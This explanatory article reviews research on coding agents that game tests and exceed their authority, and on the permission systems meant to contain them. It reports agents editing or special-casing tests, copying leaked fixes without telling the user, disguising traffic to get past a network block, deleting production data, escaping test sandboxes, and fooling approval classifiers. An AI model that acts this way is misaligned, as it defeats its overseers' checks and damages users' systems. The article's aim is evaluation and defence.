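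The agent's instructions gave the task description priority over the tests, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting repairs, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that special-cased whatever the tests checked.

These rates come from eight models from 2025. They measure cheating on tasks an agent cannot solve honestly, so they are a poor guide to how often it cheats on tasks it can solve. A few of the passes may also be misunderstandings rather than cheating. In one Django repair, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following the wrong test as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misreading of the task. A second model checking the transcripts accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating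 on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on repairs.

On the repairs, agents whose harness gave them more tools solved more ordinary tasks but also cheated more on impossible ones. Letting agents submit several times, and reporting the failed tests after each attempt, raised the average pass rate on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

### Full, read-only and hidden tests

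By default, agents in these experiments could read and change the tests that would grade them. Zhong and colleagues compared this with read-only tests, where the grader discards any changes to them before scoring, and with hidden tests.

Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to nearly zero, because an agent can hardly tailor its code to a test it has never seen. It also lowered the pass rate on the ordinary tasks, because the agents lost feedback and details that appear only in the tests, such as the `get_annotation` name in OpenAI's audit. But some of the lost passes may have been cheating. A monitor had flagged some of the passes on ordinary tasks, and when Zhong and colleagues read a sample of those, most turned out to be cheating.

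Read-only tests restored performance on ordinary tasks and prevented agents from cheating by editing tests. They worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly in that way. The OpenAI models used more varied methods, and an agent can still write code that fits only the tests, like the leap-year function above, without editing them.

### Instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also tried four prompts on the conflicting puzzles. All four prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The first two rows of this table compare those prompts. The next two make a similar comparison on the repairs, and the last two show the effect of giving the agent a way to end the run:

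| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt | Puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict prompt | Repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt | Repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop | Repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop | Repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Even without the words "pass all tests" in the prompt, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles. The strict prompt did not detectably reduce performance on the original puzzles, so there is little reason not to use one.

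The option to stop probably worked because it removed a contradiction between the prompt and the harness. The strict prompt instructed the agent to stop when it found a bad test, but the harness kept reporting failures and prompting it to try again. With the new option, the agent could submit a fixed phrase to request human help, and the harness ended the run immediately. Performance on ordinary repairs fell slightly. Claude Opus 4.1 benefited much less than the OpenAI models.

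### Cheating rates in 2026

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested several of them on one-off puzzles from the same benchmark. The models were told not to tailor code to the tests and were allowed to abort. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. That rose to 44% (30 of 68) when the prompt also stated that submissions passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, though this statement did not permit cheating.

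In another experiment, agents could read code that their teammates had submitted. Of the Luna agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting cheats only partly deterred others from cheating. When a reviewing model had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

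The shared record in these experiments was a file in each agent's working folder, so a shortcut that somebody merges into a repository might spread in the same way. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The puzzles are small, though, and GPT-5 had also rarely cheated on them under a strict prompt. A low cheating rate on these puzzles doesn't show that a model would behave as well when repairing code in a large project.

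Anthropic tests its own models on impossible coding problems, with and without a prompt that discourages cheating. These rates come from two secondary accounts of its system cards, *Reward Hacking* for the first two models and All Things How for the third:

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

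Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 cheated equally often by default, but the prompt reduced cheating far more in the later model. A team can't assume that an instruction that worked on one model will work on its successor or on a different kind of task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents on them. Kimi K2.5 took the shortcuts least often, in 20.8% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often, in 76.1%. A prompt about producing valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

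OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports an improvement in a related behaviour, staying within the assigned task. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. An agent could stay within its assignment and still tailor code to a faulty test.

### Published fixes and leaked answers

An agent doesn't need to exploit a test if it can find the solution. Benchmarks built from open-source projects are especially vulnerable because the developers' fix is usually public. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 71% of their attempts. In 152 of those 312 attempts, the agent cited the number of the issue or pull request that the task came from. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts.

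DeepSeek and Qwen attempts passed 96% of the time when the agent retrieved the fix and 71% of the time when it never used the network. The agents chose when to search, and the two groups contain different tasks, so the 25-point difference doesn't reliably measure how much retrieving the fix helped.

Blocking access and running the same tasks again gives a better estimate. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Some of the 114 losses could be ordinary variation between runs, but they cite a parallel repair of the benchmark which suggests that this variation is small. In that repair, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

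Some models look up answers only occasionally. With open network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25.

The answer can also be inside the project. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes coding tasks in which the container held the solution, perhaps in a newer release of a package or in a reverted commit. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Several other Claude models had similar rates, and the sample was too small to distinguish some of them.

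Reusing such code is often sensible in everyday work, and many developers would be annoyed by an agent that ignored an existing fix. The problem is that the agent doesn't say where its patch came from. If someone reverted the original commit because it broke something else, a developer who doesn't know the source has no reason to check for that.

Anthropic also monitors its models during training for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On the coding tasks that recent models share, its classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Cheating that earned a reward was far rarer, at about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 on a large family of coding tasks. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, and some flagged attempts may be harmless. Still, a low rate of successful cheating is a poor measure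 of how often the model tries, because it can mean that the training environment blocks most attempts.

### Closing off the answers

Benchmark designers now rely less on asking agents not to look up answers. Liu and Han replaced their prompt's ban on web access with a network block that let the agent reach only the model and a local source of packages. Dan and colleagues allow connections only to the model while the agent works. They also turn off web tools that run outside the sandbox, since a network block inside it wouldn't affect them. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, but the block still stopped it.

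An agent can sometimes find the solution in a repository's version history, even without a network connection. A benchmark starts the agent from an old version of a project, but the repository may still contain later commits, including the one with the fix. Both SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro had this leak. Dan and colleagues prevented it by removing the later history from their containers.

Dan and colleagues also changed how SWE-Bench Pro is graded. The benchmark originally ran its tests in the sandbox the agent had just used, so changes outside the agent's patch could affect the result. They showed this with a script that edited no source code and still received full marks. Their new version copies only the patch into a fresh container and runs the tests there. This caught several runs in which an agent couldn't download a dependency and made a fake one instead. Those runs had passed in the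 agent's own sandbox but failed in the clean container.

The new version also restores the test files before grading, so the instructions no longer need to tell agents not to edit them. These steps would not remove a fake dependency inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues check the patches for these separately. None of these measures can remove what a model has memorised, and the public fixes in SWE-Bench Pro are older than the models tested.

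## How do permissions and sandboxes limit an agent?

The network blocks that stop agents from reaching published fixes are one kind of sandbox. The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits regardless of what the model is trying to do. Permission rules apply earlier, after the model proposes an action and before it runs. An instruction such as "leave the server alone" is text in the prompt, so it works only if the model follows it.

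A harness can combine a sandbox, network restrictions and an approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox that usually covers the current project, with network access off by default. A separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

### A request to "clean up old branches"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of accidents with its agents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the usual program for recording a project's history, a branch is a named line of work. Developers have branches on their own machines and usually on a shared server too. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

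This is roughly what would happen if the developer relied on one control at a time. (Git deletes a branch on a server through `git push`, the command that normally uploads work.)

| Control | Branches on the server | Branches on the developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to delete local branches only | Safe only if the model follows the instruction | The agent deletes them |
| Rule requiring approval for `git push` | The harness asks first, unless the agent uses another command that the rule doesn't cover | The agent deletes them |
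| Sandbox without network access | The command fails | The agent deletes them, if the sandbox lets it write to the project's history |

None of these controls can undo a deletion. Git normally keeps the commits of a deleted local branch for a few weeks, so a developer who notices in time can restore it with one command. A branch on the server is harder to recover if nobody has a copy of its latest commits. Claude Code's snapshots of edited files don't help with either, because the agent deletes branches with a shell command rather than an edit.

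### Four causes of harm

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is excess initiative, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second is a mistake about what an action affects, such as assuming a colleague's branch is its own. The third is prompt injection, where text planted in a file, web page or tool output redirects the agent to an attacker's purpose. The fourth is misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said when it launched auto mode that it had not seen this in practice.

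Any of the four could lead to the same delete command, so blocking that command protects against all of them. An instruction helps with only some. It can tell the agent where to stop, but it doesn't tell it who owns each branch, and the agent may follow injected text instead.

A clear instruction can be very effective at stopping an agent from doing more than the user authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents through 500 small scenarios without permission checks. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't state what the user had authorised, and in none of them when it did.

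The share of runs with an overstep also varied by harness, from 1.1% to 27.7% with Sonnet 4.6. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates with every model the harnesses shared. Its rates may be lower partly because it does less, since Qu and colleagues score oversteps whether or not the agent finishes the task.

These were short tasks, with the statement of scope still in the prompt. In a long session, compaction may remove it.

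### 290 reports of damaged or exposed files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dated February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without asking.) The reports cover 13 harnesses, and most came from GitHub issues. Of the 290, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

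Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, overwriting was the most common operation (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaking secrets (17%). The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of the reports. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

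The causes overlap, so one report can count several times:

| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 |
| The model did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| Prompt injection | 21 |
| A guardrail in the harness failed | 147 |
| The harness's policy was too rigid | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The permission prompt did not show the command's effects | 31 |

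Half of the 56 unfollowed instructions involved text that had dropped out of the context window. In 77 of the 147 guardrail failures, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the reading tool could still print it with `cat`. Another 52 guardrail failures involved filters that look for forbidden commands. A filter that blocks `rm`, for example, doesn't stop a line of Python from deleting a file.

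A permission prompt can have the same weakness. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts describe similar cases, in which even an attentive person would have had trouble deciding whether to approve.

Eighty of the reports (28%) involve automatic approval, but nobody knows what share of all sessions used it, so the figure can't show whether automatic approval makes accidents more likely. Public reports also leave out accidents that an approval prompt prevented. For both reasons, the collection is better evidence of how accidents happen than of how often they happen.

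### What a strict sandbox costs

A sandbox avoids the problem of equivalent commands because it applies to every process the agent starts. But in 41 of the reports, the sandbox either blocked something the user needed, such as a test suite or a build, or failed to protect files that the agent then damaged. When a command is blocked, many harnesses offer to run it without the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues argue that repeated offers push people to turn the sandbox off.

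*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested how restrictions affect twelve combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the strictest policy, the agent worked as an ordinary user, could write to only a few folders and could reach only an approved list of internet addresses. This policy lowered every combination's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised its cost, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate and the largest rise in cost.

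Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven of the 89 tasks require something the policy forbids. On the other 82, the average pass rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early. They ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution more often, and in closely examined runs, agents that were blocked usually looked for a workaround, such as building a missing tool from source.

Most of the drop in pass rate came from tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked inside the sandbox. The pass rate fell by 15.8 points on those tasks and by 2 points on the others. A team can check for this problem by running its normal build and tests in the sandbox before giving the agent any work. Telling the agent about the restrictions might also help. Davidovich and colleagues didn't, so their agents discovered each restriction only when it blocked them.

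### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts the agent's actions into three tiers, and only the third reaches the approval classifier. The first tier covers actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, along with anything the user's rules allow. The harness suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let almost anything through. The second tier covers edits inside the project folder, which a person can review and reverse through version control. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

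The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and it removes tool outputs because injected text arrives through them. As a result, if the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whose job that is. A separate detector scans the tool outputs for injected instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

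The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to lean towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, then in the second stage it reasons about the same material before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or ends the session if it is running unattended.

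Deleting branches on the server falls into the third tier. The request was vague and the deletion is destructive, so it is one of the actions Anthropic designed the classifier to block.

### 0.4% and 17%

Anthropic published the classifier's first error rates when it introduced auto mode. It used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

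| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can release an action but never block a new one. Adding it therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. It cut the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to 40 out of the 10,000, and let through about five more of the 52 overreaching ones.

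The fallback rule helps explain why Anthropic accepted this exchange. If the harness turns to the user after 20 blocks and ordinary actions trigger a block at rate $f$, ordinary work alone reaches the limit after about

$$\frac{20}{f}$$

actions. That is about 235 actions with the first stage alone and 5,000 with both. A long task would keep stopping with the stricter classifier, and users who are tired of interruptions can turn off the checks altogether.

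The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the history on the server. Anthropic described auto mode as much better than running without checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action.

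### Later changes to auto mode

Auto mode became the default on several individual and team plans in August 2026. From release 2.1.283, it is the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A setting stored in a repository can't turn it on, so downloading a project doesn't loosen the user's permission policy.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now has a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, that it should never approve even if the user asks. The classifier also receives the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before an upload. These additions restore some of the context that the original design left out.

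Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic made changes in response, the share of Apollo's synthetic attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. This can't be read as an improvement on the earlier 17%, because the attacks were different and much more malicious. (In a separate experiment on human approval, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.)

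In a prompt injection test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models with permission checks turned off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves and the classifier had almost nothing to improve. The programmer Simon Willison would like more independent confirmation, and suggests testing with a malicious software package that gives the agent instructions for running the tests.

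Users can also combine the classifier with fixed rules. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, prohibit the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings. These rules don't depend on the classifier's decisions, so text that misleads the classifier can't override them.

### Review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex's equivalent of auto mode runs actions inside the sandbox without review. When an action needs to go outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox's limits stay the same. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask in the other three.

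*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of excess initiative. Anthropic's auto mode caught a lower share, 83%, but its 52 test cases were real and probably less obvious.

The two designs leave different actions unreviewed. Auto mode sends most shell commands to its classifier but allows edits inside the project without classifying them. Codex's reviewer does not check commands that stay in the sandbox, even destructive ones. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they caution against treating it as a guarantee of security.

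### When nobody has stated the limits

Independent tests have produced much worse error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond those targets. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checked. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the permitted targets and blocked 31.9% of those that stayed within them.

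In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They recorded each agent's proposed actions and gave them to the product's own checker twice, with the original request and with a sentence added about what the agent was allowed to change:

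| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

No checker could have done well on the task behind the alarming rates in the "original request" columns. One request was to delete old files from a certain range of tickets. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, a limit the request doesn't mention. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs.

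The figures for Claude Code are also noisy, since they are based on 24 out-of-bounds actions. When Yang and colleagues ran its checker on those actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. In 384 complete reruns with the added sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-bounds action, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. This is probably close to the best case, because the sentences came from the answer key, whereas a real user might forget a limit or state it wrongly.

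Some errors remained for other reasons. Cancelling a job by its number is hard to judge without the earlier output showing who owns the job, and Claude Code withholds that output from its classifier as a defence against injection. In one run, Codex's reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A stronger checking model did not reduce the misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 missed only one of 24 actions, but this was because it refused to give any second-stage verdicts, and the harness treats a missing verdict as a block.

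### Commands that hide what they do

A classifier can't enforce even clearly stated limits if it can't tell what a command does. `make clean` usually deletes files that can be regenerated, but the project's Makefile defines the command and could make it delete source code too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running each command before deciding whether to approve it. The proposed system, Caper, saves the container's state, runs the command there without network access and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the saved state.

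A test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless version of the same command. Caper and Claude Code's built-in classifier were compared inside Claude Code, using the same agent and reviewing model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with the classifier and 6.9% with Caper, which blocked only 2.0% of the harmless versions. On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper's advantage was smaller, at 10.0% against 14.8% for the classifier. Each task ran only once. Neither the agent model nor the reviewing model came from Anthropic, so these aren't the error rates of auto mode as people use it.

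When the reviewer had to predict the effects from the command and the files involved, rather than knowing them, it prevented about as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. Caper's main limitation is that it can restore a container but can't retrieve a sent message or reverse a deletion on somebody else's server. It therefore has to block the network during the trial run, so an action that needs the network may fail there.

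### Two deleted databases

The two best-known production accidents of 2026 both happened on third-party servers. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud when the agent ran a command in Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the command deleted everything a course platform ran on. Fortune (2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the live system as duplicates that were safe to delete.

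In Anthropic's terms, this was an honest mistake, and an instruction to delete only duplicates would not have prevented it. The missing control was a limit on the agent's access. If its login details had not allowed it to delete the live system, the command would have failed, whatever the agent believed about its target.

Cursor, a coding agent, was running Claude Opus 4.6 when it deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and the backups stored with it. PocketOS's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent sent a single web request, with an access token attached, to delete a storage volume. The hosting company, Railway, published the command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

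Either a sandbox that blocked Railway's address or a token without permission to delete would have stopped that request. A delay on the server would have made the deletion reversible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway eventually recovered the data and extended its 48-hour delay to more kinds of deletion.

### Test environments that were not isolated

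Specialists can also be wrong about whether a sandbox confines an agent. Red Hat's *Agent harness engineering* (Vaykhansky and Shaket, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at a leading laboratory escaped their test environment and compromised some of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's September assessment of its own cybersecurity tests describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

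Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Under Anthropic's earlier four-way division, recklessly pursuing an assigned task would be closer to excess initiative. In these cases, the instruction made the behaviour worse by giving the models a false reason to think their actions were harmless.

A team can find this kind of error by testing the sandbox. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues' software tries actions that the policy should block, including some meant to get around it, and checks that permitted actions still work. If any check fails, the agent doesn't start.

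## How well do people supervise agents while they work?

A sandbox or a classifier can stop an agent when nobody is watching. Many sessions also depend on a person, who may have to judge a command while doing other work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they keep control of their agents. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

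### Limits, plans and live monitoring

Developers set limits through harness settings and instruction files. One participant kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to participants relying on prompts rather than lasting instructions.

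When planning, developers draft an approach with the agent, correct it and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Some write the crucial lines themselves and leave the rest to the agent. In the date library, a developer who reads "swap the day and the month in every parser" in a plan can mention the American customers before the agent edits anything. Knowing how much detail the agent needs is hard, because what is obvious to a developer may be missing from the prompt. Participants also tended to treat a good plan as a sign of good work, which is safe only if the agent followed it.

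Participants rarely monitored agents as they worked. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning during a task, and the others skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this was because the tasks were small, so the agent finished before there was much to watch. One developer found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't reliably get it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

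These interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Live monitoring seems to be more common now that agents take on longer tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers a year later, and 57% reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed, though that figure doesn't show how much they notice.

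### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

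Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 instead of 937. The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check because they caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

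The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some of the decline may also be a selection effect, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked through them fastest.

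Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it published in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. The artificial setting is probably a bigger problem. The testers had no project of their own to lose, whereas a developer who sees a command to delete their own database has more reason to stop and a better idea of what it would destroy. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, or how many the classifier would have blocked in these sessions. Without those numbers, we can't compare how well the testers and the classifier distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

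For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work, but it is good evidence that asking for approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is reasonable despite the experiment, because the person responsible for a system may know things about it that the classifier doesn't.

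### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many people are clicking by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If one prompt in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

When Claude presents a plan, by contrast, users reject it 39% of the time. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because users often reject a plan to ask for a better one. Still, people do push back when an agent shows them something they can judge. A plan describes the intended work in ordinary language before the agent starts, whereas a permission prompt shows a single command, often while the developer is thinking about something else. That may be why plans get more scrutiny, but nobody has tested this by presenting the same dangerous action in both forms.

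Many users have also reduced the number of approval prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules are broad, such as allowing every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. So even when a harness is designed to ask for approval, a person may see only some of the risky commands.

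Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

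Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real projects, but it has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, if each mode had 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 381 sessions in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode may be safer, but the published figures can't establish that.

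### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. Of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 reported carefully reviewing most or all of the code. Among those 105, 61% also reported often approving at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

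The 61% may overstate the problem, because Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action and counted anyone who often approved at least one of them without close review. Across all respondents, the share who often did so for a given kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Some of those approvals were presumably reasonable, since a familiar request to a trusted service doesn't need much thought, but approving access to secrets without close review is harder to defend.

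Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users could both hear about more incidents and answer more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers, for six of the seven kinds of action.

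Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive kinds of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but people who inspect diffs may simply be more careful in general.

Developers mostly step in because the work is going wrong. In the survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People may overlook dangerous commands, or such commands may just be less common than misunderstandings.

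Supervision is also tiring. Although 83% of respondents agreed that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

### How people decide on a request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they answer permission requests. People consider whether the action fits the task, how much it can reach, whether they can undo it and whether the agent is working in an isolated environment. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. If the action involved deletion, 69.2% were less willing to grant permission, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

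People don't always apply these sensible rules. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to describe themselves favourably. Deadlines make this worse. One interviewee had three hours to deliver something, read nothing, and shipped the code once it passed a test. Even careful readers can't apply the rules to a command like `python3 setup.py`, because the prompt doesn't show what the script does.

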